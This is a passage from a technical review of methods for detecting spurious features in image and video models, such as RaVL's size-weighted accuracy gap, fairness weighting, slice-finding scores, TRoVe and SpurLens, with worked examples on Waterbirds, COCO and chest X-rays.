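This number always lies between half the size of the smaller group and its full size, so it reflects how many images there are as well as how they divide:

| Images with and without the feature | Size weight in RaVL | Mantel-Haenszel weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 49 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 5 and 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 25 and 25 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 100 and 900 | 0.2 | 90 |
| 500 and 500 | 1 | 250 |

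The Mantel-Haenszel weight is far larger for the class with 100 and 900 images than for the one with five and five. It also has a statistical justification. If accuracy is p in both groups, the variance of the gap (the square of its standard error) is p(1 − p) divided by this weight, so classes whose gaps can be measured more precisely count for more. The method is still used for small samples. In simulated trials with at most 150 patients, *Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials* (Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues, 2026) found that the Mantel-Haenszel test remained reliable, whereas several regression-based methods gave too many false positives when samples were very small.

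The usual formula would still be a poor way to detect spurious features, because it averages signed differences. On the Waterbirds training mix, the ResNet-50 model's gaps of +32.6 and −48.5 points average to −29.6 points, since landbirds have the larger weight. Averaging the absolute values gives 44.8 points. With different class sizes, the signed gaps could cancel out completely.

Statisticians originally used the method on the assumption that the drug has the same effect at every hospital. A spurious feature that helps one class and hurts another violates this assumption. Qiu and colleagues prove that the result is still a valid weighted average when the effects differ, but acknowledge that these particular weights may be hard to justify. The same objection applies to a weighted average of accuracy gaps. Weighting by precision favors the most reliably measured gaps, which are not necessarily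 the most important.

### Group size in fairness research and error analysis

Research on fairness has led to a similar weight. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, wanted to check a classifier on a very large number of groups, such as every combination of race, sex and age. They could not require equal treatment of every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it misclassifies. This is the fairness version of the mushroom problem. Their solution is to multiply each group's share of the population by the difference between its rate and the overall rate, and to require that the product stay below a chosen tolerance:

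share of the population × |rate in the group − overall rate| ≤ tolerance

One version of the definition compares false positive rates, which means that it looks only at people whose correct label is negative. On Waterbirds, one can treat landbirds as the negative class and count how often the model calls them waterbirds. The ResNet-50 model does so for 55.1% of landbirds on water but only 9.0% of all landbirds in the training-set mix. Landbirds on water make up 184 of the 4,795 images, or 3.8%, so the product is

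0.038 × 0.461 = 0.018

With a tolerance of 0.02, the model would pass, even though it mislabels more than half of this group.

The difference between a group's rate and the rate of its whole class is the accuracy gap multiplied by the other group's share of the class. Multiplying the absolute difference by the group's share of all images gives the absolute gap times the Mantel-Haenszel weight, divided by the total number of images. Within one dataset, the two weights therefore favour the same groups. The formula also treats the two groups in a class alike, which agrees with the remark by Kearns and colleagues that a group may be ignored if either it or its complement is small.

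Kearns and colleagues show that, with enough data, one can accurately estimate the weighted differences for all groups in a suitably limited collection at once, even if the collection is infinite. This would not be possible for the unweighted differences, since some groups might have only one member in the sample. Their definition also applies the tolerance to each group separately, so many small differences can't add up to a high score as they do in RaVL.

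Methods for finding a model's weak spots face the same trade-off between the size of a group and its error rate. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, search tables of data for "slices", groups that share certain attributes, and score each slice S of a dataset with n rows as

score = α × (error rate in S / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / size of S − 1)

The first part of the score rises with a slice's error rate, the second lowers the score for small slices, and the user sets their balance with α. The method reports only slices that have a score above zero and contain at least 32 rows or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies the same score to pictures of pedestrians, using attributes such as gender and how much of the person is hidden.

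The scores depend heavily on α. The paper's algorithm lists 0.5 as the default, but at that value no slice can score above zero, because the score equals ½ × (n / |S|) × (the slice's share of all errors − 1), and that share can't exceed 1. With α at 0.95 and class and background as the attributes, landbirds on water in the Waterbirds training mix score 3.5. Waterbirds on land score −1.0, so the method would leave them out, even though the ResNet-50 model gets 41% of them wrong, compared with 9% of all images. There are only 56 of them, and they account for about 5% of the errors.

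Size and error can be kept as separate measures. Slice Finder, described in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), tests whether each slice's errors are statistically significant, limits the proportion of false discoveries, and lets the user browse the results by size and by strength of effect. This way, a small group with a very large gap remains visible alongside a large group with a modest one. Sagadeeva and Boehm prefer a single score because it is simpler and because Slice Finder leaves out any slice that lies within a broader one it has already reported, which may hide the slices with the worst errors.

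Another approach is to measure how far a group's wrong labels agree. *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks groups partly this way, because some groups of errors are just noise. If the model mislabels most pacifiers shown without a baby as "water bottle", this suggests a common cause more strongly than if it gives each a different wrong label. Agreement is closer than group size to what Varma and colleagues mean by consistent errors. But it is uninformative when a group has only one error, or when there are only two classes, since all misclassified landbirds then have the same wrong label, so it could supplement a size weight but not replace it.

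### Rare groups count for less

With all of these size weights, a severe problem in a rare group can rank below a mild one in a common group. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) makes this objection to the definition by Kearns and colleagues, arguing that it reduces the importance of minorities. In one of the paper's examples, an extreme disparity becomes more acceptable simply because the minority is smaller. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) adds that small groups are often the disadvantaged ones.

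The alternative proposed in the 2018 paper, differential fairness, compares groups without weighting them by size. This protects small groups but brings back the difficulty with groups of one. *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (2023) mentions both sides, noting that weighting keeps a tiny part of the population from having too much effect on a fairness measure. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) warn that removing small groups from the analysis may further marginalise people who are already marginalised. In a widely used income dataset, they found that some combinations of race and gender had fewer than 50 members, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band had only one. They recommend keeping such groups and accounting for the uncertainty in their results.

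Weighting by group size is reasonable if all errors are equally bad and future images have the same mix as the test set, because a feature that causes more errors is then the bigger problem. The chest drain example shows what happens when these conditions fail. Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 950 of them with a drain, and a model recognises 90% of the cases with a drain and 40% of those without. The gap is 50 points and the weight is 0.1, so the weighted gap is 5 points. Now suppose half of the same X-rays have a printed letter in the corner, and accuracy is 6 points higher on these. The weight is 1 and the weighted gap is 6 points, so the letter ranks above the drain.

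This is correct by number of errors, since the letter accounts for 30 and the missing drain for 25, but the errors on patients without a drain are more dangerous. The group sizes may also change. If a hospital used the model only on new patients, before anyone had inserted a drain, the model's accuracy on collapsed lungs would fall from 87.5% to about 40%. If the printed letters disappeared from all the X-rays, that accuracy would fall by only 3 points.

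## Does the weighted gap find features that a model is known to have learned?

RaVL ranks feature clusters by their total weighted gap after removing those that occur in misclassified images but probably did not cause the errors, such as the leaves in pictures of beetles on flowers. It identifies the clusters to remove with a second measure, the influence score. Varma and colleagues tested the two measures together on hundreds of models that they had deliberately taught a spurious correlation, so they knew which feature the search should find.

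### The influence score

Take one cluster and one class, say flowers and beetles. The influence score uses only images that have the feature and that the model gets wrong, and only if the model is less accurate on the class with the feature than without it. RaVL classifies each region of such an image as if it were a separate picture. It picks the region with the highest score for the wrong label and checks whether that region belongs to the cluster:

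influence score = errors in which that region is in the cluster / all errors considered

Suppose 40 of 100 beetle pictures show a flower. The model correctly labels 30 of those 40 (75%) and 54 of the other 60 (90%). Because accuracy is lower with flowers, the flower cluster's influence score for beetles is based on the ten errors on flower pictures. The region that scores highest for the wrong label is the flower in seven of them, the beetle itself in two, and a leaf in one, so the influence score is 0.7. If all ten pictures also contain leaves, and accuracy is also lower with leaves, the leaf cluster scores 0.1.

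A cluster's final score is its highest score in any class. Varma and colleagues drop clusters that score below 0.25 and rank the rest by total weighted gap. The leaves are therefore dropped unless they score at least 0.25 in another class, even if their gap is as large as the flowers' gap.

The threshold is lenient enough for a cluster to pass by chance. Suppose each picture has four regions, one of them in the cluster, and each region is equally likely to score highest. In a class with ten errors, the cluster would pass 47% of the time. Using the highest score from any class makes passing easier, because a class with a single error scores either 0 or 1. A cluster that occurs in ten classes with one error each would pass 94% of the time.

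The region scores come from the model under test. They show which part of the picture most resembles the wrong label, but that part didn't necessarily cause the error. The image encoder also processes the whole picture before RoIAlign cuts out a region, so the score for a patch of bark may partly reflect the flower beside it.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, measure influence more directly. They group the patches of an image into clusters, stop CLIP's encoder from using each cluster in turn, and record how much the image's similarity to the label falls. With this method, they attributed only 9.1% of one CLIP version's errors on ImageNet to the background. Another 46.6% were confusions between similar-looking classes, such as a chimpanzee labelled "siamang", in which the model had responded to the animal itself. If most errors have little to do with the background,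 a background feature will often be present in errors it didn't cause, which is a good reason to have some filter of this kind.

RaVL's filter doesn't count errors that occur because a feature is missing. A photo of a butterfly on bare rock has no flower region that could resemble the wrong label, so flowers can pass the filter only because of errors they cause in other classes, such as beetles. The filter could therefore exclude a feature that helps one class without hurting any other. A baby in the image raises CLIP's accuracy on pacifiers by some 60 points, but if babies don't lower accuracy in any other class, there are no errors to count and the formula gives no score.

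### Teaching models a known correlation

Nobody knows everything an ordinary model has learned, so it is hard to check whether a search has found the right feature. Varma and colleagues therefore chose a feature and a class, and fine-tuned CLIP on images in which the two usually occurred together. Some of these images came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). In these, the feature was a red rectangle that appeared mostly with one class, such as the digit nine, and the captions never mentioned it. For a more realistic test, they selected photographs from COCO so that one labelled object mostly appeared with another, such as people with couches.

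Varma and colleagues built 100 datasets with rectangles and 520 from COCO, and fine-tuned two versions of CLIP on each of them three times, which produced 3,720 models. They kept a combination of model and dataset only if all three runs had learned the intended correlation strongly enough. Each run had to be more than 10 points more accurate on the linked class with the feature than without it, and more than 10 points less accurate on at least one other class. This left 654 models, which they call settings. Of these, 291 came from the 600 trained on rectangles and 363 from the 3,120 trained on COCO.

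They then ran the search on separate images in which the feature and the class were unrelated. They also supplied the regions, which were the four quarters of the picture for digits and clothes, and hand-drawn boxes around objects for COCO. RaVL still had to cluster the regions, filter the clusters and choose the top-ranked one.

Varma and colleagues measured success by Precision@10, which here is the percentage of the ten regions nearest the centre of the top-ranked cluster that contain the planted feature. The measure is strict because a search that ranks the right cluster second may score zero.

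### How often RaVL found the planted feature

The comparison included a random order of regions and the approach of Yang and colleagues, which ranks features by accuracy gap without a size weight or an influence score. The other three methods, Distilling Failures, George and Domino, look for groups of misclassified images. All of them received the same regions as RaVL. The columns show how the average Precision@10 changes when both required accuracy gaps have to exceed a higher threshold:

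| | Over 10 points | Over 20 points | Over 30 points | Over 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of settings | 654 | 369 | 234 | 168 |
| RaVL | 61.8 | 76.2 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| Plain gap detection (Yang and colleagues) | 20.0 | 25.3 | 32.1 | 42.0 |
| Domino | 17.1 | 15.0 | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| George | 19.3 | 15.9 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| Distilling Failures | 20.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Random order | 21.2 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 12.5 |

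RaVL did far better than the alternatives at every threshold. Varma and colleagues report a 191% improvement over the closest baseline, but that baseline was random ordering (61.8 for RaVL against 21.2). The figure therefore shows how far RaVL is above guessing, and is little evidence of its lead over a competent method. Plain gap detection is a more serious competitor for the strongest correlations, and there RaVL scored a little more than twice as high.

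Plain gap detection was no better than guessing across all settings. This fits the mushroom problem, in which a feature with one misclassified image can have a larger gap than the planted feature. Detection improved when the planted gaps were larger and chance gaps were less likely to exceed them.

RaVL did worse on photographs than on rectangles. On the 171 COCO settings with a ResNet-50 encoder, its Precision@10 was 46.0, which implies an average of about 67 on the remaining 483 settings. Across both encoders, it scored above 60 in only 192 of the 363 COCO settings, even though people had drawn the boxes.

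Where the search succeeded, its results helped repair the model. Varma and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP again on the 106 COCO settings with a Precision@10 above 80. Worst-group accuracy averaged 31.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 40.8% with a new training method that weakens the link between the discovered feature and the class. Showing the model more images from the small groups that RaVL had identified achieved most of that gain without the new method, raising worst-group accuracy to 37.7%.

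### How much of this comes from the weight?

Varma and colleagues also ranked the clusters with parts of the method removed. They report these Precision@10 scores for the 171 COCO settings with a ResNet-50 encoder, and for the subsets of them with larger gaps:

| Ranking | Over 10 points | Over 20 points | Over 30 points | Over 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted gap | 21.2 | 30.0 | 36.2 | 55.0 |
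| Weighted gap | 40.9 | 51.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| Weighted gap and influence score | 46.0 | 54.8 | 72.4 | 83.3 |

Across all 171 settings, the size weight nearly doubled the score, while the influence score added only 5 points. This is good evidence that the size weight works as a search tool, despite its weaknesses as a measure. With balanced images, weighting preserves most of the planted feature's gap but removes the gaps in clusters where a few odd pictures caused them.

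For the strongest correlations, the influence score seems to add more than the weight does (17 points against 12), but this column may rest on very few models. With ten regions, each setting's score is a multiple of 10, and six settings with totals of 330, 400 and 500 would give the three published averages, as would twelve or eighteen settings with proportionally larger totals. Strong correlations were apparently rare in the COCO photographs, so most of the 168 settings behind RaVL's score of 91.1 probably used images of digits or clothes with red rectangles.

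The ablation does not include the influence score without the gap, so it can't show how well that measure would have worked alone.

### What a planted feature can't test

Varma and colleagues discarded models with small accuracy gaps because they could not expect RaVL to find a correlation that a model hadn't learned. But they used those gaps to judge whether a model had learned the correlation, and RaVL uses the same kind of evidence. They would have discarded a model that responded to the rectangle on every image but seldom changed its label because the digits were easy to read. The test therefore shows that RaVL often recovers features with large accuracy gaps, but not that a large gap always means the model relies on the feature, or that a small gap means it doesn't.

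Every setting also had a feature to find, so the test does not measure how often RaVL would return a top-ranked cluster for a model without a spurious correlation. RaVL returns one whenever any cluster passes the influence filter. Some of the roughly 3,000 discarded models might have helped to measure this. One could run RaVL on those that were trained on images with the rectangle but did not depend on it, and compare the totals of their top-ranked clusters with those from the 654 valid settings.

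The entry conditions also required the feature to help one class and hurt another, which suits the influence score. This excluded cases like the pacifier and the baby, where the feature may only help. The tasks were small, with ten classes for the digits and clothes and two to five for COCO. A search with hundreds of classes produces many more gaps by chance.

Some of RaVL's apparent mistakes may have been features that the model had in fact learned. For example, a model fine-tuned on photographs of people and couches may also have learned to rely on cushions. If RaVL ranked the cushions first, Precision@10 would count this as a mistake, because it treats only the planted feature as correct.

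### Features found in ordinary models

Varma and colleagues then applied RaVL to twelve models that they had not trained themselves. They tested ten versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP, an openly available counterpart, on the SUN397 scenes, and the two PubMedCLIP models on the chest X-rays. Varma and colleagues published five examples:

| Model | Class | Feature cluster | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
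| CLIP ViT-B/16 | fast food restaurant | shop signs with text | 48.2 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | indoor pub | people | 24.3 points |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-101 | restaurant patio | chairs | 23.3 points |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | outdoor chicken coop | green plants and fences | 18.3 points |
| PubMedCLIP ResNet-50 | enlarged heart | metal clips on clothing | 15.3 points |

Some of these features are arguably not spurious. Chairs help distinguish a restaurant patio from other patios, and a sign with the name of a burger chain is good evidence of a fast food restaurant, so a person would use both. The gaps are still useful because they suggest that CLIP ViT-B/16 often misses a fast food restaurant without a visible sign, but a developer might not want to remove the link between the sign and the class.

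The metal clips are clearly irrelevant to the size of a heart, so this is potentially the most worrying example, but it is also the least secure. PubMedCLIP ResNet-50 recognised only 14.0% of the enlarged hearts, or about 15 of the roughly 110 in the test set, and the whole 15.3-point gap depends on how those few were distributed. Its overall accuracy was 74.2%, while a program that called every X-ray normal would have scored about 77%, so one might ask whether the model can do the task at all before asking which shortcut it takes.

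The labels add to the doubt because they came from another neural network. Varma and colleagues counted a heart as enlarged if that network's confidence was at least 0.60, so "accuracy" here means agreement between two models. If the labelling network also responded to clips, the clips could change that agreement without making PubMedCLIP any better or worse at judging hearts. The comparison group is also unusual, because radiologists had marked at least one foreign object on every X-ray in the set. The X-rays without clips presumably showed other objects.

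The clips raised accuracy on enlarged hearts, so errors in that class could not count towards their influence score. To pass the filter, they must have lowered accuracy on normal hearts and resembled the label "cardiomegaly" (the medical term for an enlarged heart) in enough of the resulting errors. One would expect this opposite effect if the model really depended on the clips. The size of the accuracy gap for normal hearts would therefore be valuable evidence, but Varma and colleagues report only the gap for enlarged hearts.

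They also argue that all twelve models had learned spurious correlations, since every model's total was above zero, but chance alone would also produce totals above zero.

### Searching for groups of errors

RaVL starts with features and tests whether they affect accuracy, while Domino, George and Distilling Failures start with the model's errors and look for images that belong together. George compresses the model's image embeddings to two dimensions and clusters the images within each class. Domino uses CLIP's shared space for images and texts to group images that look alike and have similar errors, then finds a phrase that matches each group. Distilling Failures looks for a direction in CLIP's space that separates a class's errors from its correct answers.

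If a model depends on flowers, such a search might return a set of butterflies on bare rock. A person has to work out what the pictures have in common, which is difficult when the answer is something missing from them. Varma and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to interpret such groups. RaVL returns pieces of photographs that show the flower itself, which are easier to interpret.

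This difference may also explain why the three methods scored below the random order in the controlled test. Errors in the linked class are concentrated among images without the planted feature, so a method that finds these images and returns regions only from them gets a Precision@10 of zero. The three methods' scores fell as the correlation became stronger, as one would expect if they were finding the errors without raising their Precision@10. Their developers also designed them for whole images, so the test is weak evidence of how well they work for that purpose.

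Some newer methods try to explain the errors as well as group them. *CB-SLICE* criticizes Domino and similar methods for taking their descriptions from a separate language or image-text model, because those descriptions may misstate why the tested model failed. *CB-SLICE* instead uses concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" and then compute the class from those predictions alone. One can change a concept's value to see whether the label changes, then group the errors by the concepts that matter most. However, this works only for concept bottleneck models, so it can't be applied directly to an ordinary CLIP model.

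The ranking in *CB-SLICE* also includes a size weight that depends on the number of images:

size factor = 1 − exp(−N / τ)

where N is the group's effective size and τ is a constant that the user chooses. With τ set to 10, a group of five errors gets a factor of 0.39 and a group of 50 gets 0.99. Beyond that, size makes almost no difference. Unlike RaVL's weight, this factor penalises a group of five however evenly the class divides, and it doesn't reduce the score of a large group because it is a small share of its class.

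*GH-ESD* (2025) extends the search to models that locate or outline objects. A language model proposes conditions under which the tested model might fail, a vision-language model finds examples, and a statistical test checks whether errors increase under those conditions. Its Precision@10 was 0.73 on a new benchmark, 0.10 higher than the baseline. The statistical test is a useful addition because RaVL ranks clusters without testing whether their gaps are larger than chance would produce.

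### From photographs to video

Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2025), in *TRoVe*, adapted the approach to models that recognise changes over time. Such a model should identify an action by its movement, but it may go by the setting instead and label a video of someone on a swing "climbing tree" because there are trees in it. TRoVe clusters individual frames and scores each cluster separately for each class:

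score = (accuracy without the feature − accuracy with it) + static bias score

The first term is the accuracy gap with its sign reversed, so a feature that lowers accuracy gets a high score. The static bias score replaces the influence score. For each misclassified video, TRoVe selects the frames that belong to the cluster, repeats each one to make a motionless video, and measures the model's confidence in the same wrong label. If the confidence is high, the frame alone is enough to produce the error. But the frame shows the whole scene, so the result doesn't single out the tree.

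TRoVe has no size weight and doesn't add up gaps over classes. A size weight might have harmed its results in the controlled test. The researchers trained 101 models on image sequences of a blue circle moving north, south, east or west. A red background, a red rectangle or a change of the circle's colour to red appeared mostly with "moving south". The test sequences had the same imbalance, so the feature was rare in the classes where it caused errors, and a size weight would have reduced the gaps in those classes.

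TRoVe's average Precision@10 was 99.1. With the static bias score alone it was 76.2, so the accuracy gap contributed a lot even without a weight. Varma and colleagues did not test the gap alone, because the gap would not specifically target features visible in a still frame. The closest competing method ranks frames by the model's confidence in them, and TRoVe beat it by 28.6%. That margin means more than RaVL's 191%, because the competitor scored well above random order. Distilling Failures scored between 60 and 69, depending on the type of feature.

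But the test was also easier in some ways. The images were very simple, and the evaluation used only the ranking for the class that the feature was known to harm. As with RaVL, the test included only models with large accuracy gaps, in this case more than 20 points.

The researchers then searched six existing video models for features that affect the recognition of 400 human actions. They found between 36 and 116 per model. For some of these, they checked the result with the object detector OWLv2, which sorted the videos again by whether the named feature was visible:

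| Model | Action | Feature | Drop in accuracy when the feature is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViCLIP-L | sticking tongue out | baby | 27.9 points |
| ViCLIP-B | pushing cart | child with toy | 23.3 points |
| VideoCLIP-XL | swinging on something | tree | 16.7 points |
| VideoCLIP-XL | sticking tongue out | baby | 15.4 points |
| ViCLIP-L | somersaulting | pool | 13.5 points |

The wrong labels support this reading. The models often labelled the babies "baby waking up" and the people among trees "climbing tree". For somersaults into a pool, they predicted labels such as "springboard diving", which may well have been right, since such a somersault is also a dive. A large gap can therefore come from ambiguous labels as well as from a shortcut.

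The detector check improves on RaVL's published examples because it confirms that the gap belongs to the feature a person named and isn't an accident of the clustering. But it used the same videos as the search, so it doesn't show that the gap would recur in new ones. An attempt to correct the errors provides stronger evidence. The researchers tuned the text prompts for videos containing a discovered feature, then tested them on separate videos. For the actions most affected, VideoCLIP-XL's top-five accuracy rose from 51.7% to 94.4%. Some of this gain may come from tuning on labelled examples, which could help even if the feature were irrelevant.

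They also tested four models that process frames separately, including three versions of CLIP, by averaging each video's frame embeddings. TRoVe found an average of 134.5 features in these models, compared with 84.5 in the video models. This is what one would expect, since a model that never compares frames has to rely on what a still picture shows.

### Searching without class labels

All of these methods need labelled images, because without the right answers there is no accuracy to compare. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, propose a search that doesn't need them. It is intended for image retrieval, where a user types a word such as "jewelry" and the model ranks pictures by their similarity to it. One model writes a caption for each picture, and another extracts the things mentioned. SPELUNKA then calculates

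over-representation = share of the top-ranked images with the feature − share of all images with the feature

If 30% of the faces in a collection are smiling but 50% of the faces ranked highest for "good" are, smiling is over-represented by 20 points. Over-representation measures the effect on the ranking directly, so it can detect a preference that never causes a classification error. However, it doesn't show whether the preference does any harm.

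Parent and colleagues compared SPELUNKA with two adapted versions of RaVL. They gave a simple classifier 16 features from each method and asked it to predict which images the model would rank in the top 5%. The scores below are the probability that the classifier puts a randomly chosen top image above a randomly chosen other image, with 0.5 meaning that it is guessing:

| Images | RaVL without class labels | RaVL with class labels | SPELUNKA |
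|---|---|---|---|
| Jewellery | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| People | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Televisions | 0.61 | not possible | 0.92 |
| Faces | 0.67 | not possible | 0.97 |

This comparison is weak evidence about the weighted gap. The version of RaVL without class labels can't calculate accuracy, so it uses only RaVL's clustering, and both versions cut the pictures into quarters instead of using boxes around objects. The task also favours SPELUNKA, because its features are similarities between an image and a set of words, and the ranking that the classifier has to predict is also a similarity between an image and a word. With only two features for jewellery, SPELUNKA scored 0.56, about the same as the two versions of RaVL.

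For accuracy gaps, it is more useful to check findings on new data, as Parent and colleagues did. They took 15 strong associations from one collection of faces and measured them again in another. Fourteen had the same direction in both, although some were much weaker the second time. For one CLIP model, the over-representation of shirts fell from 6.1 points to 0.4. A second set of restaurant photographs would allow the same check on RaVL's fast food signs.

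There seems to be no independent replication of RaVL, but there is one of B2T, a related method that describes a model's biases with keywords. *Revisiting B2T* (El Kayouhi, 2025) confirmed three of the original paper's five claims and part of a fourth. It did not confirm the fifth, because B2T failed to identify relevant labelling errors.

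## How do other group-gap measures compare, and what do they show for recent models?

RaVL's total weighted gap is one way to summarise a model's accuracy across several groups. Other papers subtract the worst group's accuracy from the average, compare only the images at two extremes, or count missed objects and false reports separately. These measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders, so whether one model counts as more biased than another depends on the measure used.

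### One set of images, several gaps

Many papers on zero-shot classification report the difference between average and worst-group accuracy, which Hasanebrahimi and colleagues simply call the "Gap":

average-minus-worst gap = average accuracy − accuracy in the worst group

A large value means that accuracy on at least one group is far below the average. It doesn't show that the feature causes the gap, because the model may recognise that group's class poorly with or without the feature.

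Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, introduced the UrbanCars dataset along with three gaps. In the pictures, the background and the second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can each match or mismatch the car. The gaps start from in-distribution accuracy, an average that weights each group by its share of the training images:

background gap = in-distribution accuracy − accuracy when only the background mismatches the car

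co-occurring-object gap = in-distribution accuracy − accuracy when only the second object mismatches the car

combined gap = in-distribution accuracy − accuracy when both mismatch the car

Separate gaps are useful because reducing a model's reliance on one feature can increase its reliance on another, as Li and colleagues found. A single worst-group figure would not show this trade-off. However, each of the three gaps averages over urban and country cars, so it doesn't show which kind loses more accuracy.

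Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, study multimodal language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. They ask whether a certain object is in the picture and measure two gaps:

recognition gap = share of "yes" answers with the cue − share without it, when the object is present

false-report gap = share of "yes" answers with the cue − share without it, when the object is absent

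A cue here is a possibly spurious feature, such as a road for a fire hydrant.

To see how the measures can disagree, suppose two models sort 400 pictures into butterflies and beetles, with 100 pictures in each group:

| Accuracy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies with flowers | 90% | 60% |
| Butterflies without flowers | 70% | 50% |
| Beetles without flowers | 90% | 98% |
| Beetles with flowers | 70% | 92% |

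Model B often mistakes butterflies for beetles, but flowers make less difference to its answers than to Model A's. To calculate a gap like those for UrbanCars, suppose also that 95% of the butterflies and 5% of the beetles in the training data appeared with flowers. Model A's in-distribution accuracy is then 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 70 = 89%, which is 19 points above its accuracy on mismatched pictures.

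| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average-minus-worst gap, equal groups | 10 points | 25 points |
| Drop from in-distribution accuracy to mismatched pictures | 19 points | 7.6 points |
| Recognition gap for "butterfly" | 20 points | 10 points |
| False-report gap for "butterfly" | 20 points | 6 points |
| Total weighted gap | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Model B looks worse on the average-minus-worst gap but better on all the other measures. The average-minus-worst gap also depends on how much weight each group gets in the average. Weighting groups by their share of the training data, instead of equally, raises model A's gap from 10 to 19 points, even though its accuracy on each group stays the same.

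Something similar happened when Hosseini and colleagues tested two real models on Waterbirds:

| Accuracy | Qwen2-VL | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 81.4% | 79.9% |
| Landbirds on land | 96.0% | 70.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 64.0% | 39.0% |

Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2 have almost the same total weighted gap, at 0.45 and 0.46. With equal groups, though, the average-minus-worst gap is 20 points for Qwen2-VL and 32 for Llama-3.2, which makes Llama-3.2 look much more dependent on the background. Its gap is larger because it mistakes more landbirds for waterbirds on either background.

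The average-minus-worst gap can even shrink when a model gets worse. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tried adding the background to the class sentences for CLIP ViT-L/14. The gap on Waterbirds fell from 51.8 to 45.7 points, but average accuracy fell from 83.7% to 56.1% and worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 10.4%. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, instead combine the two accuracies in a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low:

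harmonic mean = 2 × average × worst / (average + worst)

This gives 46.2 and 17.6 for the two sets of sentences, so it correctly reflects the decline. But it still measures overall quality more than dependence on a feature.

### Comparing only the extremes

Splitting images by whether they contain a flower treats a tiny blurred flower the same as one that fills half the picture. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead ranks the images in each class by how strongly they show the class's spurious features. The features came from a network with adversarial training, which teaches it to withstand small deliberate changes to its input and makes its internal features easier for people to interpret. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, people examined the five most important features and judged whether each belonged to the class. They found 630 spurious features in 357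 classes.

An image's rank depends on the average strength of its class's spurious features, after an adjustment that puts them on a common scale. The measure is

spurious gap = accuracy on the k highest-ranked images − accuracy on the k lowest-ranked images

Moayeri and colleagues set k to 10 and tested 89 models on ImageNet's validation images. Every model's average accuracy was 10 to 30 percentage points lower on the lowest-ranked images than on the highest-ranked ones. The CLIP models did better on the lowest-ranked images than their accuracy on the highest-ranked ones would predict.

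The average combines opposite effects, since the models did better without the spurious features in 15.7% of the classes. The average gap for "car wheel" was −54.2 points, because pictures that show much of the car can lead a model to choose one of ImageNet's car classes, which is arguably correct in some cases. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the highest-ranked images contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the lowest-ranked.

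Classes with large gaps in one model tended to have large gaps in others, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Moayeri and colleagues infer that the training data matters more than the training method. This is plausible, but all 89 models also classified the same 20 pictures per class. A few unusually hard pictures among the lowest-ranked could widen the gap for every model, even if the spurious feature had no effect.

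Comparing equal numbers of images is an alternative to RaVL's size weight. Suppose the ten butterfly pictures ranked highest for mushrooms form one group and the ten ranked lowest form the other. The single mushroom picture from the earlier example can then change the gap by only 10 points instead of 100. Gaps for different features and classes are also comparable in precision, since each is computed from the same number of images.

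Comparing only the top and bottom of the ranking gives a sharper contrast because it leaves out the doubtful cases in the middle. But it discards information about how common the feature is. A cue that affects 500 pictures can have the same gap as one that affects 50, whereas RaVL's size weight uses the whole dataset and favours the cue that accounts for more errors.

Comparing equal-sized groups from the top and bottom of a ranking works badly when too few pictures show the cue. Suppose 30 of 1,000 pictures show a cue that changes accuracy by 20 points. If each group has 100 pictures, even a perfect ranking puts 70 pictures without the cue in the top group, so the measured gap is only 6 points. Groups of 30 would recover the full gap, but the estimate would be less precise. RaVL would compare all 30 pictures with the other 970 and multiply the 20-point gap by a size weight of 0.06, giving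 1.2 points.

The images at the two ends of the ranking may also differ in more than the cue. If the detector is most confident about sharp, well-lit pictures, leaving out the middle of the ranking can increase the difference in picture quality as well as the difference in the cue.

A ranking that depends on how hard images are to classify can create an accuracy gap even when the spurious feature has no effect. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) ranks images without human judges, by how early a network learns them, assuming that images with more spurious features are easier to learn. The ranking was designed for retraining models and would be a poor basis for measuring an accuracy gap, because images that one network learns early are likely to be easier for other models too, with or without a spurious feature.

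### Missed objects and false reports

SpurLens applies the comparison of extremes to newer models and doesn't need people to judge the features. The search for one object has five steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often appear with the object. Further questions to GPT-4 remove parts of the object, near-synonyms and things that a detector can't locate, such as sunlight.
2. The detector OWLv2 looks for each remaining cue in every picture. The picture's score for a cue is the detector's highest confidence in it.
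3. For each cue, SpurLens takes the K pictures with the highest scores and the K with the lowest. K is 100 for COCO and 50 for the ImageNet tests.
4. The model under test answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about each picture, and SpurLens averages the answers.
5. SpurLens keeps the cue with the largest gap.

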